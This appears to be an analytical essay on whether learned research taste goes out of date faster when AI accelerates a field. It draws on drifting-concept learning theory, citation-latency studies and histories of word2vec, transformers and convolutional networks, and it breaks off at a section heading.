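# Do research heuristics expire faster when AI accelerates a field?

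## Research heuristics and the argument that they expire faster

Research taste is the ability to judge in advance which research directions and experiments will produce useful results. Scientists need it because they can't try everything. AI companies now delegate a growing part of AI research to AI systems, and how much they can delegate depends partly on whether those systems can choose what to work on. People acquire taste largely by seeing which past choices worked well, and models can learn it in a similar way. But if automated research compresses years of progress into months, the conditions behind those lessons may also change within months, and judgment that once served a researcher for a decade might need relearning every year.

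### How people and models learn to choose

Suppose a researcher has one week of computing time and wants an image classifier to make fewer mistakes on new photographs. She can add a new regulariser, a training penalty that discourages the model from memorising its examples, or she can remove the mislabelled photographs and retrain the old model. Cleaning the data helped more in ten of her last twelve projects, so she does that.

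Her rule of thumb is a research heuristic, meaning a rule or learned tendency for choosing among research options. Taste consists of many such heuristics. In *Two rules for good research taste*, agarriga uses the word in nearly this sense, for how working scientists decide which problems to tackle and which papers to read, and warns against becoming attached to a method because its equations are attractive. Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* collects other heuristics, including Rachel Prudden's suggestion to imagine that another group has already published the planned paper and ask whether it would be exciting to read.

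The data-cleaning rule is an object-level heuristic, one about particular methods or topics. Prudden's is a meta-heuristic, one about how to choose or learn. The advice to test the riskiest assumption first is also a meta-heuristic. Here, it would mean checking a hundred photographs by hand to see whether mislabelling is common. The data-cleaning rule becomes worthless once datasets arrive clean, but there is no obvious point at which checking the riskiest assumption first would stop being useful.

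*LLMs Don't Have Superhuman Research Taste*, a post about testing how well language models select experiments, takes its definition of taste from Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, who both study how neural networks work internally. Olah and Nanda use the term somewhat more broadly, to cover every open-ended decision in a project. Nanda holds that taste is mostly learned, and he compares learning it to training a poorly initialised network that needs a lot of varied data. Getting enough data is difficult. Researchers may learn within hours or days whether they designed an experiment well, but they can wait months or years to learn whether they chose a good research problem. He therefore expects people to become good at tactical decisions well before strategic ones.

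Much of Nanda's advice is about learning more from scarce feedback. He tells researchers to write down a prediction before seeing a result, to work out afterwards whether luck, execution or judgment explains the result, and to guess a mentor's answer before asking for it. A mentor's answer has the great advantage of being immediate, but it reflects the mentor's taste, which can also become outdated.

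A model can learn from the same material. Each finished choice between two options, together with a judgment of whether it worked out, makes an outcome label. Engineers show the model both options as they stood before the choice, have it estimate how likely each is to turn out better, and adjust its weights so that the option that did turn out better scores higher next time. Over thousands of pairs, the model may learn regularities that nobody has written down. Outcome latency, the time between choosing a direction and being able to judge it reliably, limits how recent those lessons can be.

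At present, much of what AI agents learn while doing research is never trained into their weights. In the project that *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes, AI agents helped develop a new AI system, and they got past difficulties mainly when a human researcher supplied missing context or diagnosed the fault. What an agent learned from a failed run stayed in that session or its records. The researcher carried the lesson into the next run, and later tasks needed similar diagnoses again.

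### The half-life of a heuristic

The half-life of a heuristic is the time it takes for its advantage over guessing to fall by half, and the same measure works for a judge's taste as a whole. Guessing gets half of all two-way choices right, so a judge who gets 80% right has a 30-point advantage. If she learns nothing new, she will be right in 65% of choices after one half-life, 57.5% after two, and about 54% after three. With half-life h, her accuracy after a time t is 0.5 + 0.3 × 2^(−t/h).

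The 80% figure is illustrative, but it is close to a measured one. Baig, Joren and Benton built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The task is to predict which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. They estimate that experienced researchers get 77% right. Frontier models ranged from about 41%, no better than chance, to 60% for Anthropic's Fable 5. With only 92 pairs, the sampling error is roughly ten points either way, so even the best model's lead over guessing is barely established. The benchmark also measures only agreement with researchers' preferences, since nobody ran the proposals to see which would have worked better.

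A judge's advantage over guessing shrinks because the correct verdicts on research options change. The drift rate measures how fast they change, for example as the share that flips per year. Suppose a judge was right 80% of the time when she stopped learning, and a quarter of all verdicts have flipped since, in equal proportion among those she had right and those she had wrong. She is still right on three quarters of the original 80% (60 points) and is now right on a quarter of the other 20% (5 points), so her accuracy is 65%. Her advantage over guessing has fallen from 30 points to 15, which means one half-life has passed. Once half the verdicts have flipped, she does no better than guessing. If each verdict has a 5% chance of flipping in any given year, the half-life is about six and a half years.

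A field need not change at a steady rate. Roughly the same research choices may work for years and then stop working within a few months. A half-life averaged over that history would underestimate how long heuristics last in the stable years and greatly overestimate how long they last when the field changes.

### The argument in six premises

1. People and models learn taste from choices made under past conditions.
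2. Research itself changes those conditions.
3. Automated research changes them sooner.
4. Reliable verdicts on research directions do not arrive sooner in proportion.
5. Taste is therefore staler by the time anyone uses it, and people and models must relearn it from few fresh outcomes.
6. This slows or caps recursive automation, in which AI systems improve the AI systems that do the research.

Different writers have stated parts of this argument, but none appears to state all of it, so the version here combines their work. Oliver Sourbut comes closest in *You Can't Skip Exploration* (2025). He mainly argues that even the fastest reasoner in the world, with everyone's general knowledge, would still have to run experiments to discover anything new, and that a feel for which experiments will be informative comes from experience in the domain. He grants that some principles of exploration carry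 over between fields, but treats the domain-specific part as a kind of capital that loses value as the research frontier moves, slowly in steady fields and perhaps very rapidly in AI.

Sourbut put the point more sharply in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast of how AI systems might automate AI research. He treats research taste as a stock that grows with experiments and depreciates as the field moves on to larger models and different data, where the old heuristics no longer generalise, until the researcher is back to trial and error. Reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would raise the stock once but would not increase the flow into it. Sourbut leaves open how fast the stock depreciates, and most of the argument depends on that rate.

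The data-cleaning rule shows how research can change its own conditions (premise 2), so that a heuristic can expire because it worked well. Cleaning works, so more people do it, and somebody automates it. Datasets then come clean from the start, and the next researcher to choose cleaning over the regulariser wastes her week.

The claim that verdicts lag behind (premise 4) draws on several sources. Drago observes in *The Future of Taste* that training a model on vague, long-horizon tasks may mean letting it carry them out and measuring the result far in the future. His example is a model that would have to pitch a start-up, found it and steer it to success or failure before anyone could send back a training signal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that physical steps, such as manufacturing better chips, can be sped up only so far and will dampen self-improvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI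 Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a delay in its equations, τ, which is the whole interval between a gain in AI capability and its return as higher research productivity. This interval is longer than the wait for a verdict because it also includes building and deploying the improved system, but a slow verdict would lengthen it.

The phrase "few fresh outcomes" (premise 5) fits the choice of a research programme better than it fits experiments that finish in a day. If moving the frontier one step takes 1,000 such experiments, a human expert might see ten of them at first hand, while an AI system whose copies pool their results could learn from all 1,000. The system would then have far more up-to-date experience than any person, however quickly the frontier moved. Pooling helps much less with choosing a research programme, because there may be only a handful of programmes in each regime and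 running more copies does not make any of them finish earlier. So if taste does become outdated under automation, it should do so first in the strategic decisions where Nanda already finds feedback slowest.

How much stale taste would matter to recursive automation (premise 6) depends on how heavily that automation relies on taste. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, it relies on taste a great deal. Once AI systems write all the code, further gains in coding help less and less because computing power for experiments becomes the bottleneck. The fastest simulated takeoffs usually involve a "taste-only singularity", in which AI capabilities double at ever shorter intervals through better taste alone. This depends on taste improving faster than new ideas become harder to find. Expiring heuristics would slow that improvement. Sourbut complained in his comment that the forecast seems to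 treat taste as a generic competence, which would leave no place for this effect.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports a different worry about the same bottleneck. Sceptics hold that current systems lack research taste and problem selection, the abilities most likely to drive a takeoff. A system that acquired these abilities could still face expiry, because judgment that is good this year might be poor next year. The survey adds that the sceptics' argument sets no limit on what AI systems can achieve under human direction. The expiry argument is also weaker in that case, but it still applies because people's taste goes out of date too.

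Slowing automation is also very different from capping it. Expiry slows automation if it just keeps causing failed experiments and retraining. It caps automation only if heuristics become more outdated as research speeds up, until running more experiments no longer makes up for choosing them badly.

### Calendar time and event time

The argument depends on its two claims about speed: that automation makes conditions change sooner (premise 3) and that verdicts do not speed up as much (premise 4). Both matter because staleness depends on outcome latency divided by half-life. If drift is again 5% a year and verdicts take two years, the judge's newest lessons concern choices from two years ago. If she would have scored 80% on those, she scores about 74% on today's. If automation then speeds up research tenfold, twenty years' worth of drift fits into two. If verdicts still take two years, she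 scores just under 54%, barely better than a coin toss. If verdicts also come ten times sooner, after about ten weeks, her score is 74%, the same as before the acceleration.

This is clearer in event time, which counts papers published or experiments finished instead of years. Suppose a heuristic loses half its advantage over 10,000 experiments in its field, and a verdict on a new direction takes 2,000. Running all of these experiments faster changes neither number. In general, if drift speeds up by a factor s and verdicts by a factor r, staleness is multiplied by s/r, so taste becomes fresher when verdicts speed up more than drift does. The argument therefore holds only if some step in reaching a verdict stays on calendar time while the rest of research speeds up. That step could be a long training run, building a chip factory, or waiting for other groups to try a method and keep or drop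 it.

The argument also assumes that the extra events change which verdicts are correct. Small variations on one recipe do not, so if most experiments are of that kind, ten times as many will not bring ten times the drift.

Historical data seldom separate event time from calendar time. One commenter beneath *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2013 comparison by Nagy and colleagues across 62 technologies. Wright's law ties falling costs to the number of units ever produced, which is a form of event time, whereas a generalised Moore's law ties improvement to the passing years. Wright's law did slightly better, but the two were close because production often grows exponentially. For semiconductors alone, another commenter's rough plot gave calendar years a slight edge over cumulative investment. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible,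 a commenter reports that training speed rose as a power law in the number of attempts and not in calendar time. These comparisons measure progress rather than the expiry of judgment, but they show why decades of steady growth are a poor guide here, since the effects of event time and calendar time are hard to distinguish until the pace changes abruptly.

### What each kind of evidence can test

Learning theory can be used to calculate how much feedback a learner needs when the right answers keep changing, but only if we know how fast they change. Records of how long researchers waited to learn whether a direction had succeeded are direct evidence on premise 4. So are tests of whether proxies, which are quick measures such as early citations, match long-run outcomes. An accurate proxy would remove most of the wait, and most of the argument would then no longer hold.

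Citation data provide the longest record of change in research. They show how long findings stay in use, and they can be used to calculate the reference age, the number of years between a paper's publication and that of a work it cites. But they measure research taste only loosely, because researchers keep citing a method long after it has stopped being a promising choice. Career studies measure judgment more directly, because they can show whether experience becomes a handicap when a field shifts. For models, the most direct test is a temporal holdout, a test set dated later than all of the model's training data. If accuracy falls as the test papers get further from the training date, the rate of decline gives an estimate of the half-life.

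Retraining experiments measure how much of its earlier ability a neural network loses when engineers train it on new data, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The usual way to limit the loss is replay, which mixes old training data into the new, but for research taste, some of the old data teach lessons that have expired. Reports from AI laboratories can show which steps of research have become faster and whether reaching a verdict is one of them. Growth models can then estimate whether a given rate of expiry would stop recursive automation, slow it or barely affect it, though the estimates are only as good as the half-lives and latencies used as inputs.

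## How much feedback a learner needs when the right answers keep changing

A judge who stops learning loses her advantage as the right verdicts change. If she keeps learning, she can replace outdated lessons, provided she gets enough new outcome labels. Since the early 1990s, learning theorists have studied how many labels she needs. The number depends on how much the right verdicts change between one label and the next, not on how much time passes.

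Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, introduced the problem with a Rip van Winkle who repeatedly falls asleep and wakes to a slightly changed world. Each time he wakes, he must judge whether a randomly chosen action suits the current state of the world. He learns the right answer just before he goes back to sleep. Between one waking and the next, the right answers change for at most a share Δ of all possible actions. Helmbold and Long asked how large Δ can be if Rip is to stay below a given error rate.

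For a judge of research, each waking brings one outcome label, and Δ is the share of verdicts that flip before the next.

### The trade-off between old and new labels

Helmbold and Long's learner uses only the most recent labels and picks, from a fixed family of rules, the one that disagrees with the fewest of them. The difficulty is deciding how many labels to use. Including more makes it easier to tell a good rule from one that matched the labels by chance, but the older labels are more likely to be out of date.

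Let r now be the number of outcome labels that arrive each year, D the drift rate and w the length of the window in years, so that the window holds rw labels. Let d be the complexity of the family of rules, measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest number of options for which the family contains a rule to fit each possible pattern of verdicts. For example, a checklist that adds up weighted scores on 19 features and approves any proposal above a cutoff has d = 20. Adjusting the weights and cutoff can make it fit the outcomes of 20 suitably varied proposals even if those outcomes are pure chance, so a real test of the checklist takes more than 20 labels.

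Suppose for now that some rule in the family gets every verdict right. The learner's error then has two parts:

- Estimation error comes from having too few labels. A rule that is wrong 5% of the time survives about 20 labels before one of them exposes it, and a more complex family has more wrong rules to eliminate. With rw labels, the rule that the learner picks is wrong in roughly d/(rw) of cases.
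- Drift error comes from labels that have expired. The oldest label in the window is w years old, and up to Dw of all verdicts have flipped since then.

The total is roughly

error ≈ d/(rw) + Dw.

Lengthening the window reduces the estimation error and increases the drift error. The total is smallest where its slope is zero, which means −d/(rw²) + D = 0. Solving for w gives the best window:

w = √(d/(rD)).

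At that length the estimation error and the drift error both equal √(dD/r), so the least possible total is

error ≈ 2√(dD/r).

Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, state the trade-off in almost this form. They add the average drift over the last m labels to d·log(m/d)/m and choose the m that makes the sum smallest. The formula here drops the logarithm and all constants.

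The error depends on the drift rate D and the feedback rate r only through their ratio D/r, the drift per label, which is Rip's Δ. This would be true of any correct formula built from these quantities, because D and r are both measured per year while error and complexity have no unit of time, so the years must cancel. Speeding up drift and feedback by the same factor therefore leaves the error unchanged, unless some other delay still takes the same amount of calendar time.

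No learner could do much better in the worst case. Helmbold and Long prove this with an example about water trucks. A truck rolls slowly down each of d dusty roads, either spraying water or empty, and the learner doesn't know which. From each label, the learner finds out whether one random point on one random road is wet. Points that no truck has reached are dry, but points behind a truck are wet only if it is spraying, so the learner has to guess about them until a label has landed behind that truck. When the trucks are slow, such labels take a long time to arrive, and the stretches behind the trucks keep getting longer. By the time the labels arrive, the learner is guessing on roughly √(dΔ) of all points. In research, each road would be a type of project whose prospects may have started to change, and nobody can know whether they have until somebody finishes a project that the change would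 have affected.

### A worked example

For the checklist with d = 20, 1,000 labels a year and a drift rate of 5% a year, dD/r is 0.001. The judge gets about 6.3% of choices wrong, even though a perfect rule exists at every moment. Her best window is 0.63 years, or 632 labels.

If drift rises tenfold to 50% a year and feedback stays the same, the error is 0.2. The best window shrinks to 0.2 years and holds only 200 labels. This is the situation in premise 5 of the expiry argument.

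If feedback also rises tenfold, to 10,000 labels a year, the error goes back to 0.063. The best window is now about 23 days (0.063 years), but it still holds 632 labels. The judge therefore has to relearn ten times as often, but after the same number of finished experiments as before.

In practice, feedback may speed up by less than drift does. The error then grows with the square root of the gap. If drift rises tenfold and feedback threefold, it is about 0.12. The square root also makes low error expensive, because halving the error takes four times as many labels. Rearranged, the formula gives the feedback that a learner needs for a target error ε:

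r ≈ 4dD/ε².

These numbers are all illustrative, because nobody has measured d or D for research taste and the proofs contain loose constants. In the first example, Helmbold and Long's lower bound on the error is only about 0.4%, while the upper bound they prove for their learner is several times 6%. The formula is much better at predicting how the error changes with drift and feedback than at predicting its size.

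It still shows roughly what happens when feedback is very scarce. Suppose a field produces verdicts on five research programmes a year. With d = 20 and 5% drift, the formula gives an error of 0.89, which guarantees nothing, since a coin toss is wrong only half the time. Nobody could learn a 20-part checklist for choosing programmes from outcomes that arrive so slowly, with or without automation. A rule with d = 2 would have an error of about 0.28. So if experienced researchers do choose programmes well, they probably don't do it by fitting a complicated rule to recent outcomes. Their rules may be simple, the right answers at that level may change slowly, or they may borrow lessons from neighbouring fields.

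A learner can also reduce d by relearning only what has changed. If 15 of the 20 parts of the checklist never change and the judge already has them right, she only has to track the other five, and her error in the first example halves to about 0.03. The formula overestimates the error of a judge whose meta-heuristics last while her object-level heuristics expire, as long as she can tell which are which.

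### When no rule is perfect

In research, no rule is right about everything, since a promising direction can fail because of a bug and no checklist covers everything that matters. The learner can only hope to come close to the best rule available. Even that takes more labels than it would if some rule were always right, as this section has assumed so far.

When a perfect rule exists, a single mistake is enough to eliminate a candidate. When every rule makes mistakes, the learner has to compare how often they do. To tell a rule that is wrong 20% of the time from one that is wrong 25% of the time, she needs hundreds of labels, because chance alone can easily produce a gap of five points in a small sample. The estimation error therefore falls only with the square root of the number of labels. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*,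 summarise the result of earlier work. In the notation used here, the trade-off becomes

error above the best rule ≈ √(d/(rw)) + Dw.

The best window is now (d/(4rD²))^(1/3), and the smallest error is about 1.9 × (dD/r)^(1/3). In the first example, the window doubles to 1.26 years and the error triples to 0.19. If the best checklist would be right 80% of the time, the judge is right about 61%. If drift is ten times faster and feedback stays the same, she isn't guaranteed to beat a coin toss.

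| Change from the first example | Error if a perfect rule exists | Error above the best rule if none is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.063 | 0.19 |
| Drift ×10 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Drift ×10, feedback ×3 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Drift ×10, feedback ×10 | 0.063 | 0.19 |

Halving the error now takes eight times as many labels. But a mismatch between drift and feedback raises the error proportionally less. If drift increases tenfold and feedback stays the same, the error roughly doubles instead of tripling. If both speed up equally, the error still doesn't change.

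Mohri and Muñoz Medina point out in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* that nobody should expect the error to fall to zero as data accumulate, because old data describe conditions that have since changed. Barve and Long proved in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* that no learner can do better than the cube root in the worst case. Real drift may be easier to handle than the worst case. Mohri and Muñoz Medina mention work by Freund and Mansour that improves the bounds when the rate of change is constant, and a field that moves steadily in one direction might offer the same advantage. Mazzetto and Upfal proved that a learner who doesn't know the drift rate in advance can choose the window from the data alone and do almost as well.

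Research may fall between the two columns of the table if a good rule identifies the better option every time but luck reverses some of the verdicts. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, analysed this case when the probability of each reversal is safely below one half. In principle, the error then follows the square root again. But for weighted checklists, they give evidence that no learner with a realistic amount of computing time can do better than the cube root. This evidence depends on an unproven conjecture about which problems are hard to compute. If the conjecture holds, luck alone is enough to move a practical learner towards the right-hand column.

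### Falling accuracy without expired heuristics

The drift rate should count only the changes that alter which rule is best. Theorists often measure drift by the discrepancy, the largest change in the error of any rule in the family. In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Brock and Nagler (2026) consider a prediction problem in which the true relationship never changes but the random noise around it keeps growing. Every rule's error rises, so the discrepancy rises too, and a learner who relied on it would throw away her older data. But those data are still useful because the best rule hasn't changed, and throwing them away makes her estimates worse.

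Something similar could happen in research. Suppose automated laboratories take on riskier projects, and more of these projects fail for reasons that nobody could have foreseen. Every judge's accuracy would fall, just as it would if their heuristics had expired, even though the heuristics were as good as before. Retraining on recent outcomes alone would be a mistake. For the same reason, a fall in a model's accuracy on later papers is not enough to show that its heuristics have expired, because later papers might be harder to judge.

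### Effective and nominal numbers of labels

In the formula, r counts independent labels, but many research results are far from independent. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments a year, 20 on each of 50 ideas, and all 20 experiments on an idea succeed or fail together because they share its central assumption. The 1,000 results then count as only 50 independent labels, which raises the error in the first example from 0.063 to 0.28.

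Brock and Nagler (2026), in *Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization*, analyse two ways a set of labels can provide less evidence than its size suggests. One is giving some labels more weight than others. If the weights add up to 1, the effective number of labels is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, a formula that goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish. With equal weights, 632 labels count as 632. If the learner gives half of the weight to the latest ten, all 632 count as only 39. Giving recent outcomes more weight keeps her up to date but leaves her with much less evidence.

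Correlation between results also increases the learning error. In Brock and Nagler's bound, it multiplies the main part of the error by 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …), where ρₖ is the correlation between results k steps apart. If neighbouring results have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls by 10% with each further step, the factor is 19. A thousand labels are then worth about as much as 53 independent ones.

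This matters for automation because the easiest way to run ten times as many experiments is to run more variations on the same ideas. A laboratory that runs 10,000 experiments on 50 ideas still has only 50 effective labels. However, such variations may also add little drift. Whether the learner gets enough feedback therefore depends on how many verdicts flip per independent lesson. Nobody can calculate that ratio from the number of experiments, or from the measured output of AI laboratories unless somebody works out how much of that output is repetition.

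### Sudden changes, untried directions and drift that research causes

The basic theory assumes gradual drift, but fields can also change abruptly. The version by Hanneke and colleagues allows occasional large jumps. After a jump that overturns most verdicts, earlier labels are misleading, and the learner has to start again. For a learner starting fresh, the error bound in Bartlett's *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution* (1992) first falls in proportion to d/t, where t is the number of labels so far, and then levels off at a floor that depends on the drift. With d = 20 and a perfect rule to find, getting back to an error of 0.063 would take about 320 new labels. That is nearly four months at 1,000 labels a year and less than two weeks at 10,000. But if jumps also come ten times as often at the faster rate, the judge spends the same share of her time recovering.

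The mix of options also changes as new kinds of project appear and old ones vanish. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) covers the case in which both the options and the right answers drift. The combination adds little difficulty for the learner as long as both change slowly.

Rip van Winkle has two other advantages over a researcher. The first is that he learns the answer at once. A label that arrives L years late adds roughly DL to the error, however many labels follow. The second is that he learns whether an action was right even if he judged it wrong, while researchers get labels only for directions that somebody tried. A laboratory that gave up on new regularisers years ago will get no label showing that they have started to work again. Suppose only a tenth of the 1,000 yearly labels concern directions that the current rule rejects, and that these directions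 drift just as fast and are just as complicated to judge. The error on them is then 0.2, the same as under tenfold drift. Cheap automated experiments could help, because a laboratory that can run thousands of them can use some to test directions it expects to fail. That would not work for directions that take a whole research programme to test.

Finally, in Helmbold and Long's model, the way the world changes is fixed before Rip first wakes, so nothing he does can affect it. Research, however, changes its own field. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) studies a related problem, estimating a learner's average future error. It separates drift caused by the learner's own choices from drift that comes from outside, and either kind adds to the error.

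The source of the drift matters for automation. If every experiment that helps change the field also gives the learner a label, then D rises in proportion to r, and the error stays the same however fast research goes. Drift grows faster than feedback when the field changes because of experiments whose results the learner never sees. A competitor's unpublished work can have this effect, and so can new chips or larger training runs that change which methods work before anyone has retested the old choices.

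## How long it takes to learn whether a research direction paid off

A researcher who picks a new direction may wait years to learn whether she was right. How long she waits depends on how success is measured. Citations provide the largest record, prizes mark the most celebrated discoveries, and the history of a single method can show when other researchers became convinced that it worked.

### When citations arrive

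*Attention decay in science* (Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues, 2015) tracks citations to papers in medicine, molecular biology, chemistry and physics. In most fields, a paper's yearly citations peak two to seven years after publication. The average time to the peak has fallen steadily in all four fields, but part of the fall may be an artefact. The analysis leaves out papers that peaked after 2005, because their peaks might still move, and this excludes more slow-peaking papers among recent publications than among early ones.

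These figures come from tracking papers forward in time to their later citations. Yin and Wang (2017), in *The Time Dimension of Science*, show that tracing citing papers back to their references gives a different distribution of ages, partly because the literature keeps growing. Only the forward method measures how long it takes other researchers to respond to a new result.

Researchers need not wait for the peak if early citations predict later ones. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, tested this on 463,348 physics papers published between 1893 and 2010. In their model, papers with many citations attract more, novelty fades, and papers differ in "fitness", which stands for how strongly the research community responds to them. The total number of citations t days after publication is then

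c(t) = 30 × (e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/σ)) − 1).

Here λ is the paper's fitness, μ determines how soon the citations come, and σ determines how long they keep coming. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 as time passes. The lifetime total is therefore 30 × (e^λ − 1), or about 52 citations for a paper with λ = 1, however quickly they come.

A journal's early citations can fall while its papers' predicted lifetime citations rise, if the citations take longer to arrive. This happened at *Cell*. Between 1996 and 2005, the predicted lifetime citations of a typical *Cell* paper rose from 366 to 573, but the time it took to collect most of them also rose, from 2.4 years to 4. The journal's impact factor, which counts only early citations, fell from about 39 to about 30 over roughly the same period, so judging by the impact factor alone, the papers would have seemed to be getting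 worse.

Wang and colleagues then fitted the model to the first five years of citations for papers from the 1960s. Thirty years after publication, 93.5% of the papers were within the predicted range. But that range extends two standard deviations either way, and most papers are easy to predict because they never collect many citations. Early citation counts stop matching later ones for the most cited papers, which a judge of research would most like to recognise early. *Prediction Methods and Applications in the Science of Science* (2020), a survey, also reports that the model is less accurate for highly cited papers and that critics think it overfits.

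*Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2024) looked at a field closer to AI, following 3,710 papers on language processing from 2016. The papers' citation counts in 2023 had a correlation of 0.40 with their counts in the year of publication, 0.64 with those a year later, and 0.82 with those from 2019. Squaring these correlations shows that the early counts accounted for 16%, 41% and 67% of the variation in the 2023 counts. A usable verdict therefore took one to three years. The correlations were slightly lower for about a million biomedical papers.

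Church and colleagues also found that early citations predicted later ones far better than the publication venue did. However, *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (2015) describes an earlier comparison in which the journal's impact factor was the better predictor in mathematics and computer science. So it isn't clear how far the language-processing result applies to the rest of AI research.

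Citation counts also show only which papers became important, not which of their methods were still worth choosing years later. Between 2019 and 2023, language processing turned largely to big pretrained models, yet the citation ranking of the 2016 papers hardly changed.

### Delayed recognition and Nobel Prizes

Some papers, which bibliometricians call Sleeping Beauties, go almost unnoticed for decades and then suddenly become popular. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) looked for them among 22 million papers, using a measure that sets no minimum for how long a paper must go unnoticed. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year. For each year in between, they divide the shortfall below the line by that year's citations (or by 1 if there were none), then add up the results. A paper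 whose citations grow steadily scores 0, while one with no citations for ten years and then ten in its peak year scores 45.

Even that modest example would rank in the top 1%. Scores range continuously up to 11,600, with no gap between ordinary papers and Sleeping Beauties, so Ke and colleagues conclude that delayed recognition is not a rare exception. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what became principal component analysis, a standard way of simplifying data, did not start to draw many citations until 2002. Statisticians had been using the technique for decades by then, so the citation date is much later than the date the technique proved useful.

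It is hard to say when a research direction has failed for good, because some papers are widely cited only after years of neglect. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), van Raan recalls his earlier finding that the longer a paper goes with almost no citations, the much less likely it is to become widely cited. A laboratory that abandons a neglected direction after a few years will therefore usually be right, but in a few cases it will be wrong.

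Nobel Prizes often come decades after the discovery, and the wait has grown. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) found that 11% of physics prizes before 1940 went to discoveries more than 20 years old, compared with 60% after 1985. The share rose from 15% to 52% in chemistry and from 24% to 49% in medicine.

Becattini and colleagues suspect that groundbreaking discoveries have become rarer, which would lead the committees to reward older work. Yian Yin, a computational social scientist, told Scientific American that breakthroughs may instead have become so common that deserving winners have to wait. Neither explanation implies that experts now take longer to recognise a good result. In some cases, though, the evidence itself took decades. Theorists predicted the Higgs boson in the 1960s, and the prize came in 2013, only a year after physicists at CERN found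 the particle.

### Three cases from machine learning

Machine learning researchers usually find out sooner whether a direction paid off. In January 2013, Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, a method for turning each word into a vector, or list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. In June 2014, Baroni, Dinu and Kruszewski published a systematic comparison in which methods of this type clearly beat older ones based on counting which words occur together. But in 2015, Levy, Goldberg and Dagan traced much of the advantage to tuning choices that also improved the older methods. Fixed word vectors still remained a standard choice until October 2018, when Google's results with its BERT model showed how much better it was to compute a new vector for each word in each sentence.

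BERT's results also settled whether the transformer, a network design that Vaswani and colleagues had introduced for translation in June 2017, was useful for other language tasks. OpenAI had shown with its first GPT model in June 2018 that a transformer could be trained on general text and then adapted to many tasks, and BERT, which was also a transformer, broke records on eleven. The leading language models were still based on the transformer in 2025.

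Convolutional networks, which scan an image for the same small patterns everywhere, took much longer to gain acceptance. LeCun and colleagues trained one to read handwritten digits in 1989, but most researchers working on recognising objects in photographs preferred hand-designed features. They changed their minds in 2012, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network in the ImageNet contest and got 15.3% of images wrong by the contest's measure, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Convolutional networks then dominated until about 2020, when transformers trained on enough data began to match or beat them.

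| Method | First paper | Verdict | Latency | How long the verdict then held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | January 2013 | June 2014 | 1.4 years | about 4 years |
| Transformer | June 2017 | October 2018 | 1.3 years | at least 7 years |
| Convolutional networks for photographs | 1989 | 2012 | 23 years | about 8 years |

Researchers learned whether word2vec had paid off about a quarter of the way through its period of dominance. For the transformer, that share was much smaller. For convolutional networks, they waited nearly three times as long as the period of dominance that followed.

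Only part of the 23 years was latency. In the 1990s, researchers didn't have a million labelled photographs or the graphics chips to train networks on them, so avoiding convolutional networks for photographs may have been the right choice at the time. The right choice changed when the data and chips arrived, which is an example of drift. Counting from the release of the ImageNet dataset in 2009, the latency was about three years.

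The three famous successes in the table suggest that one to three years is a realistic time for learning whether a major machine learning method paid off. They can't show what is typical, though, and failed directions often have no clear date when they were found to have failed. The dates in the table also depend on which result one accepts as convincing.

### What the delay costs

If researchers need L years to learn whether a choice paid off, the lesson has lost some of its value by the time they learn it. If heuristics in the field have a half-life of h years, the lesson keeps 2^(−L/h) of its original advantage over guessing. With a half-life of five years and a wait of two, that is 2^(−0.4), or about 76%.

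Suppose automation makes the field change ten times faster, and the half-life falls to six months. If verdicts still take two years, four half-lives pass before a lesson arrives, and only 6% of its advantage remains. If 1.7 of the two years also shrink tenfold and the other 0.3 stay the same, latency falls to 0.47 years and 52% of the advantage remains. The last column of the table applies these shares to a judge who would get 80% of choices right with fresh lessons.

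| Situation | Latency | Half-life | Advantage kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 2 years | 5 years | 76% | 73% |
| Field 10× faster, latency unchanged | 2 years | 6 months | 6% | 52% |
| Field 10× faster, 1.7 years of latency also 10× faster | 5.6 months | 6 months | 52% | 66% |
| Field and all of the latency 10× faster | 2.4 months | 6 months | 76% | 73% |

In general, let C be the part of the latency that speeds up with the field, F the part that stays fixed, and s the speed-up. The latency becomes C/s + F and the half-life becomes h/s, so the share that remains is

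2^(−(C + sF)/h).

The compressible part of the delay has the same effect on a lesson's advantage at any speed, but the fixed part reduces that advantage more as s grows. If the fixed part is 0.3 years, lessons arrive with half their advantage gone once the field moves 11 times faster. At a hundredfold speed-up, about 1% remains, and keeping half would require cutting the fixed part to 12 days.

The five-year half-life and the split of 1.7 and 0.3 are assumptions, and nobody has measured either for AI research. The formula also covers only a judge's newest possible lessons. Most of her experience is older, so she would do somewhat worse than the formula implies unless she could learn from a quick proxy outcome before the final result is known.

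### Which parts of the delay AI can shorten

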